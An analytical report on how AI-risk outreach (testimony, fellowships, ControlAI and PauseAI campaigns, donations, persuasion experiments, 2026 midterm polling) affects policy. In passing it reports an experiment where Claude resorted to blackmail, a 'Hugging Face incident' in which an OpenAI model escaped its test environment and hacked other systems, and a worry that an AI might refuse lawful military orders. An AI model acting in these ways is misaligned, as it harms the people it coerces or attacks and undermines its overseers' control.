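The attention also caused trouble when one of the scenario's creators moved his forecast to a later date. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, reacted angrily. According to Marcus, a long-standing critic of the scenario, Krishnan felt misled. Forecasters should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, but officials who have publicly relied on a date may resent the revision, and a year in the work's title makes that more likely.

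A targeted briefing can get a strong reaction without a mass audience. In June 2025, Beall testified before the House committee on competition with China. He told members that they were probably numb to headlines about an AI race, then argued that there were two races and that the one for commercial dominance was better understood (Beall, 2025). Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes the responses. Representative Jill Tokuda drew on Beall's testimony to ask about countries losing control of superintelligent AI, and Representative Dusty Johnson suspected that the hearing had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues.

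The testimony is good evidence that one well-placed witness can have the same effect as a bestseller, at least on the people in the room. Headlines may also have helped. Beall was grateful that they had at least partly woken people up, and one member asked about a widely reported experiment in which Anthropic's Claude resorted to blackmail. The hearing didn't settle anything. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi was already working on a bill to require that advanced AI be safe, so the testimony can't have prompted it. In the same week, Congress looked ready to stop states from regulating AI for ten years.

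By April 2026, disclosures by AI companies had given lawmakers a more immediate reason to worry than a popular book on AI risk published some months earlier. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reproduces an account of a House roundtable at which many members brought up these disclosures, such as Anthropic's about Mythos, a model it was withholding from most customers because of its hacking abilities. Representative Eli Crane asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". An evaluator who noticed only the book could easily credit it with alarm that a company's announcement had caused.

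The influence of staff is just as hard to trace. At the same roundtable, Representative John McGuire worried that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces take lethal action. His office had recently hired a former TechCongress fellow, Joshua Chavez, to cover defence technology. The concern could have come from Chavez, from a news story or from McGuire himself.

Private briefings are usually a cheaper way than popular works to explain the risk to a few hundred legislators and senior officials. But a popular work, unlike a briefing, lets an official assume that colleagues, journalists and voters have heard of the problem too.

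### The dispute over funded fellows

Placing fellows in public offices has a political downside that a count of placements doesn't measure. Horizon began with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It received another $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, a foundation run by Open Philanthropy's donors, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

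Some Horizon fellows have worked on export controls for advanced chips, a policy many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow while his office helped draft letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's relationship with China. Banks later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority in buying the best chips. His office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, so the timing is at most weak evidence of the fellow's involvement.

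Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on policies that matter to their funder. He describes the arrangement as the AI industry inserting its staff into Congress. That description fits poorly with donors who mostly want tighter controls on AI, although The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that Open Philanthropy was also an early backer of OpenAI. Stretton's objection still holds, because a donor who pays the salary of someone helping to write a law may gain influence that other citizens lack, whatever the donor wants. Other critics fear that such fellows will draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain technology companies now.

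Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions and doesn't screen applicants for ideology, and that the host office directs each fellow's work. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic claims about AI.

The party balance is better evidence against partisanship than against donor influence, since a donor who wants export controls would want allies in both parties. The lack of screening for concern about AI risk is a stronger reply to the charge of donor influence, but it weakens the case for the fellowship as AI safety work. If Horizon really doesn't select for that concern, an evaluator can't count every fellow as a gain for AI safety, and some may work against measures its funders favor.

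Another answer to concerns about donor influence is to spread the funding more widely. TechCongress takes no corporate money and no more than 20% of its budget from any one funder. Talos has found that some European institutions are reluctant to accept staff paid for entirely by a single American donor, and it has been looking for other donors. Future of Life Institute's *Talos Network* (2026) records a grant of $129,000. The grant makes Talos less reliant on a single donor, but the institute itself campaigns on AI risk, so the grant may not reassure critics worried about influence.

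Someone who reads a book about AI risk and then takes an ordinary government job at an ordinary salary raises none of these questions. This is an advantage of broad outreach, but it shrinks as more readers apply for funded fellowships.

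## Campaign and funding records on volunteers and donors

Most people who act on a video or book about AI risk email a representative, go to a march or give some money rather than change jobs. Campaign groups count these actions, so their records are the closest thing available to evidence on how often an audience acts. But the groups also use the counts to raise money, and outsiders have checked few of them.

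### What the campaigns report

ControlAI wants governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its staff brief lawmakers in person, and its website lets the public write to their representatives. ControlAI (2026) reports that more than 30,000 people used the website to send over 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers between December 2024 and January 2026. It also worked with online creators on 14 videos.

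PauseAI, a federation of mostly volunteer groups in more than fifteen countries, wants an international treaty to pause the development of the most advanced AI. Its British chapter published an account of its first year (PauseAI UK, 2026), which included a march through London and an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The groups themselves supplied all the figures in this table.

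| | Resources | Public action | Lawmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, December 2024 to January 2026 | Fewer than 15 staff | 30,000 people sent 160,000 messages | More than 110 in the UK signed its statement |
| PauseAI, 2023 to mid-2026 | Under $600,000 in total | About 200 people a month apply to volunteer | German chapter briefed over 40 members of the Bundestag |
| PauseAI UK, first year | About £100,000 a year | About 300 people marched | 63 politicians signed its letter |

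Staff numbers allow a rough estimate of what ControlAI's messages cost. If twelve employees each cost $100,000 a year (an invented figure), they would cost $1.4 million over fourteen months, or about $9 a message and $47 for each person who wrote. This overstates the cost of staff time, because the same people also briefed lawmakers and dealt with the press, but it leaves out any payments to creators. If PauseAI UK had spent its whole annual budget on the open letter, each signature would have cost about £1,600, but that budget also covered two conferences and the march.

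These totals don't show how many people came from a particular video or book. The creators who worked with ControlAI have more than 20 million subscribers combined, so even if all 30,000 people had come from the videos, that would be one person for every 670 subscribers. The Siliconversations video, made solely to prompt emails, did far better, with one email for every 40 views.

PauseAI UK sees its job as organizing people who are already worried about AI. It expects new concern to come mostly from progress in AI and from groups that specialize in mass communication. If that is right, a popular video and a local PauseAI chapter both contribute to recruiting a volunteer. PauseAI UK also says that about half the people on the march were with Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns on harms AI is already causing, so not everyone came because of the risks from future AI.

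Concern alone may also be a poor predictor of who turns up. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied people who applied to join Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their ties to other participants and their experience of organizing, rather than in how strongly they believed in the cause. Emailing a representative is much easier than going to Mississippi, so a video may be enough to prompt an email but not to persuade someone to run a local group for two years.

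Some messages make people more concerned but less likely to act. 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a review of research for campaigners, describes tests that Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline ran on a climate group's mailing list. They sent some people a standard message and others the same message with an added paragraph on how climate change would threaten their food or health. The added paragraphs made readers more favorable to environmental action, but the food warning reduced petition signatures by 15% and the health warning by 13%. In a later test, a message about the health benefits of clean energy increased signatures.

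AI safety campaigners have reason to worry about this result because they mostly warn people about harm. However, the people in these tests had already joined a climate group's list and knew about the problem. Someone who has never heard of the risk from AI may need a warning before acting.

### What a message to a lawmaker can do

The economist Lucy Page cites a 2018 survey in which 23% of Americans said they had contacted a politician in the past year. Two randomized experiments, both in American state legislatures, have measured how much such contact changes legislators' votes.

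Daniel Bergan, a political scientist at Michigan State University, ran the first experiment in New Hampshire with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. He randomly assigned 120 state legislators to two groups. Supporters of the coalition's bill emailed only one group, and Bergan compared how the two groups voted. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, a review of the evidence on such campaigns, the emailed legislators received about three emails each, and support for the bill was 20 percentage points higher among them than in the other group.

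Twenty points is a very large effect for three emails, and the sample was small. If each group had 60 legislators and about half of them would have voted for the bill anyway, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 2 to 38 points. The emails probably helped, but the true effect could be much smaller.

Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, describes a second experiment, which he ran with Rick Cole in Michigan on a bill requiring schools to adopt a policy against bullying. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill, and put those who agreed to help through to their legislator's office. Bergan and Cole randomly assigned legislators to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls. Legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill, and the number of calls made no detectable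 difference.

Bergan warned that the effect would presumably be smaller on well-publicized or polarizing issues. Few people were following the bullying bill, and the parties had no settled positions on it. AI regulation was similar a few years ago, but by the 2026 elections it had become a prominent issue with well-funded groups on both sides. The experiments are therefore a better guide to a little-noticed state bill on AI than to a major federal one.

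A member of Congress also hears from many more people than a New Hampshire legislator, who represents about 3,000 constituents. A member of the US House represents about 250 times as many. In 2013, a member of Congress typically received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week. If all of ControlAI's 160,000 messages had been spread evenly across Congress, each member would have received about five a week.

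*Writing Your Representatives* estimates that changing the outcome of one vote takes about 17,000 messages in the Michigan legislature and 2.2 million in Congress, with a plausible range for Congress of 810,000 to 17 million. At the central estimate, 160,000 messages would have about a 7% chance of changing one vote in Congress, which would be an impressive result for a small organization if the law were good. But the estimate assumes that every message is equally useful, which doesn't fit the Michigan result, and that people are writing about a particular bill. The same review describes ControlAI's standard letter as a general expression of concern about extinction, so the letter isn't tied to a vote that a legislator could change.

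Standard letters also take little effort to send, and legislators know it. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* reports a survey of state legislators in which the volume of messages had no effect on their responses to prominent issues and a negative effect on less prominent ones. This conflicts with Bergan's results, which deserve more weight because he recorded real votes. Both could still be right, since three emails from a district of 3,000 people may look like local concern, while hundreds of identical ones may look like a mailing list campaign.

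ControlAI's British campaign gives a rough idea of how emails about AI compare with meetings. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) reports that ControlAI's British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails by May 2026, and estimates that these led five to ten lawmakers to sign its statement, or one signature per 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The post is by two members of Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They disclose this conflict of interest and say that ControlAI commented on a draft. At the same rate, the 2,000 emails from the Siliconversations video would have produced one or two signatures.

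Meetings worked much better. About three staff held more than 160 meetings with British politicians, and roughly half of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed afterwards. That accounts for about 80 of the 125 who had signed by May, so several dozen must have signed by some other route, such as replying to an email from ControlAI. There was no control group, and politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the invitation.

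Experiments on lobbying give some reason for caution about these briefings. *Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2024) reports four experiments conducted with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. Policy information from the lobbyists had no detectable effect on legislators' positions, but the same kind of information from a legislative staffer did have an effect. The lobbyists met legislators only once or twice, and lobbying may depend on longer relationships. Even so, the result is a reason to produce policy staff, whether through fellowships or outreach, since legislators seem to trust staffers more than lobbyists.

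The case for mass emails is stronger if they make briefings more effective. BlueDot Impact spoke to about 30 people in AI safety, mainly in Britain, and several said a lack of public support was one of the main obstacles to good policy. At a PauseAI conference in Brussels, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. An experiment could test whether emails have this effect by having constituents write to a random half of the lawmakers ControlAI is about to brief.

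### Signatures are not votes

ControlAI's British statement says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. A lawmaker who signs takes a public position that colleagues and journalists can hold her to, but she doesn't promise to support any particular bill. She can also sign without angering her party's leaders, who might care much more about how she votes.

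ControlAI's supporters have also acted in Parliament. The House of Lords has held two debates on superintelligence, and in March 2026 eleven MPs sponsored an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment, which ControlAI helped to draft, would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not considered it by May.

Most of these supporters also have little control over what becomes law, because ministers decide which bills the British government introduces. In official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and AI companies or their allies, and about one with ControlAI. Many of those meetings were surely routine, but ministers who meet with the industry so often could easily ignore 125 signatures.

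The same post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it at or near the top for how quickly it recruited lawmakers. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, one of the eight, best supports the case for broad outreach. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion, and the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began. The bill became the Climate Change Act in 2008. The campaign is a good example of public pressure leading to a law, though more than 100 organizations took part and most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem.

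Even large organizations struggle to turn broad support into pressure on politicians. Greenpeace collected 223,737 pledges from voters for its Project Climate Vote but reported only 10,315 emails to candidates, about one for every 22 pledges. A few months after PauseAI UK's open letter, Google gave the UK's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 3 Pro before release, which it had not done for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The letter may have contributed, but Google could have had other reasons.

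### Small donors and large ones

Money for AI safety comes mostly from a few very large donors, and a single grant can be larger than what a public appeal is likely to raise. *Our funding*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, lists a $22.7 million grant to the group from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Matching that grant would take about 455,000 people giving $50 each.

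The Future of Life Institute has a longer donor list but also relies on large gifts. Its *Finances* mentions more than 1,800 donations since 2014. One of them, from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, was worth $665.8 million in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*. In 2023 one person gave $600,000 of the $624,714 the institute took in, and everyone else gave the remaining 4% or so.

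ControlAI's American organization also had one main donor. It received between €110,001 and €120,000 in donations from February to December 2025, nearly all from Secure Future Research, according to the Bundestag's lobby register (2026). Foreign groups that want to lobby in Germany must disclose their funding in the register. The donation figures cover only the Washington organization, so they don't show what the British campaign cost.

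PauseAI depends more on small gifts, which have raised little. When PauseAI UK appealed for the £100,000 it needs each year, individuals gave about £5,000, enough for 18 days. In a Christmas appeal, PauseAI (2025) asked for €21,000 to pay ten volunteers €175 a month for a year. It told readers what a volunteer could do with the money, which is probably a good approach. In an experiment that 50CAN describes, a letter about a charity's future plans raised more than a standard letter, while one about its past successes did not. Even if the Christmas appeal had met its target, it would have raised less than a tenth of the $300,000 a year that PauseAI says it needs to survive.

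Small donors have been most valuable at the start of a project. Holly Elmore quit her job to organize protests in the United States because individuals gave her between about $400 and $10,000 each, according to PauseAI US, the group she later founded. These donors belonged to Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and they didn't need a tax deduction. They were hardly a mass audience, since they had already decided to give money away and only had to choose this cause. The group soon needed larger funders too. Elmore (2024) explained in *AMA* that in November 2024 the group had money only until the end of the year because the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it nothing in its main round.

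The records show that mass reach has brought in little money from small donors. They don't show whether it has brought in large donors, because they list what people gave and not what persuaded them. Buterin made his fortune outside AI safety, and he could have first come across the subject in a book, an article or through a friend. MIRI could find out more by comparing the number of first-time donors before and after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025, and by asking each one what prompted the gift. It would need to separate the book's effect from that of any matching offer, since donors who would have given anyway may wait for one.

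### Money in the 2026 elections

Elections have drawn much larger sums. Two networks of super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts, took opposite sides on AI in the 2026 midterm elections. Public First supports candidates who want stricter regulation, while Leading the Future supports those who prefer light federal rules.

Scripps News (2026) reported in September that Public First Action, part of the first network, had raised $80 million, half of it from the AI company Anthropic. NDTV Profit (2026) also names Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei and other AI safety advocates as funders, so Anthropic and people connected with it may have given more than half. Leading the Future had raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz. Both networks therefore get most of their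 money from people and companies in technology. Public First Action would have needed 800,000 donors giving $50 each to match Anthropic's $40 million.

Outreach might also make people less willing to fund the other side. Brockman gave Leading the Future $25 million in early 2026 and planned to give another $25 million. He dropped the second gift after many OpenAI employees objected to the network's part in defeating Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a congressional primary. In October the investor Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said he wouldn't give again either.

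If an outreach campaign deserved even 1% of the credit for Brockman's decision, its share of the money kept from Leading the Future would be $250,000, more than PauseAI UK spends in a year. But OpenAI's employees work on AI every day and hardly needed a popular video to learn about its risks, and they were reacting to a particular defeat. Public concern about AI may have made the gift more embarrassing, though the reports contain no evidence of this.

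Withdrawing the gift may not have changed much in November either. Leading the Future had raised $125 million by September and spent at least $54 million on the midterms, so it probably wasn't short of money. The loss could matter more in later elections, especially if it discourages other executives from donating. But a campaign that makes regulation more likely could also increase donations from companies, because they would have a stronger reason to pay to stop it.

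Anthropic's share of Public First's money makes it harder to present the network as speaking for a worried public. Anthropic sells AI and might benefit from rules that cost its smaller competitors more. Even if it wants regulation for good reasons, voters may see two groups of technology companies fighting each other. Tiffany Muller of End Citizens United, which campaigns against big money in politics, responded to both networks by talking about what "these AI companies" were prepared to spend.

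Public First's defenders can reply that an advertisement's funding has no bearing on whether voters agree with it. If most people want AI regulated, a company that pays to elect candidates who will regulate it is helping the public get what it wants. Regulation would also bind Anthropic. If the network had refused the money, it would have had half as much to spend against a better-funded opponent.

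Polls can settle whether public support for regulation is real, regardless of who anyone's donors are. They are less useful for addressing the worry about who decides what regulation means. Public First can promote only some candidates and policies, and it has an incentive to avoid any that would cost it half its income, such as a ban on training more powerful models.

The Future of Life Institute avoids depending on large technology companies by refusing their money, which it can afford to do because of Buterin's gift. For groups without such a gift, small donors and volunteers may be valuable beyond the money they bring in, because a group with thousands of them can show that it doesn't depend on a company. Public First could show its independence from Anthropic by backing a measure that the company opposes.

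## Experiments on whether AI risk messages change public attitudes

Campaign records show how many people wrote to a lawmaker, but many of them may have been worried about AI before they saw any video. Randomized experiments can show whether a message changes minds, and a few groups have run them with messages about AI risk. Others have asked people which messages they find most persuasive, which doesn't show whether those messages changed their views.

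### Whether extinction messages raise concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions that described AI as a threat to human survival. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing different kinds of harm.

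The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 equals the effect of 28 in every 100 readers moving up one point and the rest not changing their rating. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31, but that rise could easily be chance given how many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi were testing.

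The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as some critics of the AI safety field say. Extinction headlines may have had this effect in the second experiment, where people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten. But that difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction, and the larger third experiment found no such drop, so any distraction is probably small. In the third experiment, people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

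*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), a smaller poll by the research group AI Impacts, found less movement. It asked 500 Americans how likely very advanced AI was to wipe out humanity or take away most of its power. After each person read one of eleven short arguments, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average, around 24%, rose by about 1.3 percentage points. In an earlier round that included counterarguments, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimates and seven raised them. That sample was tiny, but the result is relevant because voters will hear counterarguments too.

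One of the eleven arguments, that AI might contribute a lot to music production, was a decoy. Participants rated it the third most compelling, and it raised risk estimates more than two of the real arguments did. Some of the change after any message is therefore noise. The appeal to expert opinion did worst, probably because it cited an expert risk estimate of around 5%, lower than many participants' own.

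The decoy is a reason to be cautious about three studies that had no control group. The first is a test by the Existential Risk Observatory, described in *Paper Summary* (Otto 2023). The second is Noah Wilson's pilot study of four short texts. The third is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares 2026), which polled the audience at a Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

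| | People | Message | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otto | 500 American and Dutch adults | One of ten videos or articles | Average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3% |
| Wilson | 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family | A text that took about three minutes to read | 79% said they were more concerned |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people who came to the talk | About an hour of talk, discussion and questions | Average estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9% |

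Wilson's result is the weakest because he asked people how the text had affected their concern, and a polite reader would say it had increased. Soares gave the Harvard talk, and Kestin moderated the discussion. Still, of the 15 attendees who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Chance alone would rarely produce such a one-sided result, so the talk probably changed the answers newcomers gave that evening. Some of them may have felt social pressure, even though the poll was anonymous.

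None of the ten self-described experts in the room raised their estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a similar result from a survey of 111 AI experts. Their concern rose slightly after they read AI safety texts, but the change was too small to rule out chance. If these messages work mainly on people who haven't heard them before, each new video will persuade fewer people as the subject becomes more familiar.

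### Which messages people say would move them

The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants more public engagement with AI, is the source of much of the case that concrete harms move people more than extinction does. It has published two studies that measured different things. The first, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe. It measured how concerned they were about AI and how high a priority they gave it, but didn't test whether a message could change either.

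*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, written partly by Seismic staff, draws on that survey. In the survey, 57% of the public were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. The paper also cites various polls in which around 60% were concerned about losing control of AI, so people seem about as worried about that as about jobs. A difference between the two concerns appears only in the paper's second study, a message test.

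In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions about AI risk messages. Each question showed four messages, drawn at random from a set of 18, and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The set covered six themes, with three messages on each. Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

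This method, called maximum difference scaling, is a good way to rank messages because it forces people to choose, but the ranking doesn't show whether any of the 18 messages would get people to act. The test measured only how willing people said they were to act. It had no control group, and nobody had to sign anything. Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad message can lower the theme's average a lot. The mental health theme would have averaged around zero without a line about an AI therapist that did very badly.

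Seismic's focus groups give another reason to doubt the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

A more recent study suggests that a message about losing control of AI can also be concrete. For *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the research firm Engagious had focus groups rate scripts as they listened. The July script cited warnings about catastrophe from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer seemed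 like scaremongering to them.

Engagious gives no numbers, though, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. The effect may have come partly from those changes or from different participants. Seismic ran its test before the incident, so the low score it found for existential risk may not apply to messages that cite a real case.

A message that changes opinions may not lead to action. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 14,779 British adults talked with an AI model for about seven minutes. The model argued for a real petition with some participants, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, and discussed something neutral with the control group. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment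 and 19.7 in the second.

Giving people facts about the issue changed opinions the most but got the fewest signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how much a version of the conversation changed opinions and how much it increased signing, but they compared only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate correlation.

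None of the petitions was about AI risk, but if the pattern holds there, a study that measures only attitudes will miss much of a video's effect because it won't detect viewers who already agreed and decided to act after watching. It will also overstate how useful newly convinced viewers are to a campaign.

### Why an experiment is not a constituency

Hoes and Gilardi measured attitudes right after people read the headlines, so they didn't test whether effects would last until an election, which may be months away. Otto didn't measure how long the effects lasted either, but cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

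Political scientists have found that the effects of persuasion sometimes fade quickly and sometimes last. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw, 2011) randomized the timing of advertisements for the governor of Texas and found a large effect on voters' preferences that had mostly gone within about a week. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) found that opinion articles still affected readers' views a month later, though less than at first.

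One plausible reason for the difference is that an article gives readers arguments about a policy they may not have considered, whereas an advertisement for a famous politician competes with many other advertisements. An AI risk video was more like the article in 2023, but it may be closer to the advertisement in the autumn of 2026, when AI is in the news every week and super PACs are advertising on both sides.

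People also choose what they watch. Before the Harvard talk began, 93% of the people polled already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same words. Experiments avoid this self-selection by paying people to read or watch, but many of those people would never have clicked on the video. If the people who do click mostly agree already, an experiment will overstate how many people a video persuades. But it could understate the number if curious people are easier to persuade. Researchers could test this by letting some participants choose between an AI risk video and something else, and assigning the rest to one or the other.

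A video can also change people's opinions about AI without making the issue more important to them. In Seismic's survey, people ranked AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Two analysts at The Argument, an online magazine, similarly said that American voters treat the danger as theoretical until they see it in their own lives. One feared that it would take a crisis to change this.

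An experiment could measure salience directly by asking participants to choose between pairs of invented candidates who differ on AI, taxes and health care. If a video made people more willing to choose a candidate who would regulate AI over one whose tax policy they preferred, it would have raised AI's salience.

### The dispute over concrete harms

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that campaigners should start with harms people already recognize. Its model is environmentalism, which joined separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy into one political cause. Its main example is the suicides of teenagers who had become attached to chatbots. Anger over those deaths could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability for developers, all of which would also apply to more dangerous systems.

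In a survey reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people who expected AI to affect them badly had a stronger preference for regulation that puts safety first. The survey can't show that their personal worries caused this preference. People who saw AI as a greater risk favored safety over innovation more than others did, but differed much less on whether governments or companies should set the rules and whether the rules should be international. Campaigners for a treaty would have to argue separately for government control and international rules.

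The opposing view is that a coalition formed around jobs and children may settle for rules on those issues alone. Parents might be satisfied with age limits for chatbots, and workers with money for retraining. Neither measure would restrain a company that trained a dangerous model and used it only internally, because such rules apply to products that people use. The paper accepts that a campaign could stall in this way and says organizers would have to deliberately link each harm to wider regulation.

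The focus group results partly support the first side. Participants backed six policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. But these policies would place little burden on participants, and support might fall if a rule delayed a medical treatment or raised prices. The focus groups also didn't test a ban on training more powerful models, which is closer to what ControlAI and PauseAI want.

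Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that a campaign could warn about both extinction and present harms, since warnings about extinction didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. But the dispute is about whether messages about present harms build support for rules on the most dangerous systems.

An experiment could test this with four randomly chosen groups. One would see messages about jobs and children, another messages about extinction, a third both in sequence, and a fourth nothing about AI. A month later, researchers would ask all four whether they supported two laws, each with its costs spelled out:

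1. A narrow law, such as age limits for chatbots.
2. A law that required a licence to train the most powerful models.

If the first side is right, the messages about jobs and children should raise support for the licensing law at least as much as the extinction messages do. If the second is right, those messages should mainly raise support for the age limits. To test whether a partial victory would weaken support for licensing, the researchers could also tell half of each group that the age limits had already passed.

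Such a study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points between two groups, when about half of people support a law, researchers need roughly 4,400 people in each group. A study with four groups would need about 17,500 people, or 25,000 at the start if 30% drop out before the follow-up. Hoes and Gilardi recruited fewer than half of that 25,000 for all three of their experiments combined. The larger study would still probably cost less than a single well-produced video.

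### How many viewers would have to change

In the earlier worked example, outreach trailed the fellowship by 1.16 research hires when organizations hired only half of outreach's non-research candidates. If a good law is worth a thousand research hires, outreach can close that gap by raising the law's chances of passing by about 0.12 percentage points. If every 100,000 people who would vote on AI regulation raise those chances by one percentage point (again an invented figure), outreach needs to add about 11,600 such voters.

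The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat from AI, had 5.8 million views on YouTube. If half of those views came from American voters who each watched once, the trailer reached 2.9 million voters, and one in 250 would have to start voting on AI and keep doing so. A much larger share would have to change their minds at first, because some will change back and others will never vote on the issue.

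| Share of changes that last | Share of those people who would vote on AI | Share of viewers who must change at first |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.6% |
| 1/2 | 1/10 | 8% |
| 1/2 | 1/50 | 40% |
| 1/10 | 1/10 | 40% |
| 1/10 | 1/50 | Impossible (200%) |

These are net shares, so a viewer who turns against regulation cancels out one who comes to support it. In the AI Impacts poll, the share who raised their estimates was five percentage points larger than the share who lowered them. That is not far from the 8% in the second row, but raising an estimate slightly is a much smaller change than deciding to support a law. If 100,000 voters add only a tenth of a point to the law's chances, every share in the table is ten times higher, and only the first row remains realistic.

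A campaign may do better with people who already agree. If viewers resemble the voters in the 2023 poll, about 70% of them, or 2 million people, already think the risk should be a global priority. The campaign would need to persuade only about one in 90 of these people to vote on the issue, even if half of those it mobilizes later lose interest. The Siliconversations video got one email for every 40 views, so similar rates are possible when the request is small and the audience is interested. Voting on the issue is a bigger request, since it may mean giving up a candidate people prefer for other reasons, and none of these experiments tested whether an AI risk video can persuade people to do that.

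## Elections and polls as evidence of a voting constituency

In the United States midterm elections of 3 November 2026, candidates across the country campaigned on AI, and dozens of towns voted on data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI models run on. Democrats won heavily, and voters rejected data centres almost everywhere they were on the ballot. Estimates of how many Americans based their vote on AI vary with how pollsters asked the question.

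### How many people voted on AI

In the NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. But the subject ranked last of five issues, well behind government corruption at 90% and the cost of living at 89%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026).

Many people call everything important when a question of this kind lets them. By contrast, only 1% of respondents to a poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, said AI drove their vote, the lowest share for any option (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

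Both figures could be accurate. A voter who is furious about her rent and uneasy about AI might call both crucial, but only the rent would make her switch candidates. So 23% is too high as a measure of salience. The 1% is probably too low, because someone who blames a data centre for her electricity bill may have picked the cost of living. At a turnout of 110 million, close to that of recent midterms, 1% is 1.1 million voters, or about 2,500 in each congressional district, and 23% is about 25 million.

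The exit poll also combined AI and data centres in one question. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report the same percentages as answers about data centres alone. A farmer worried about his well and a programmer worried about human extinction would have given the same answer, so the published figures can't separate them.

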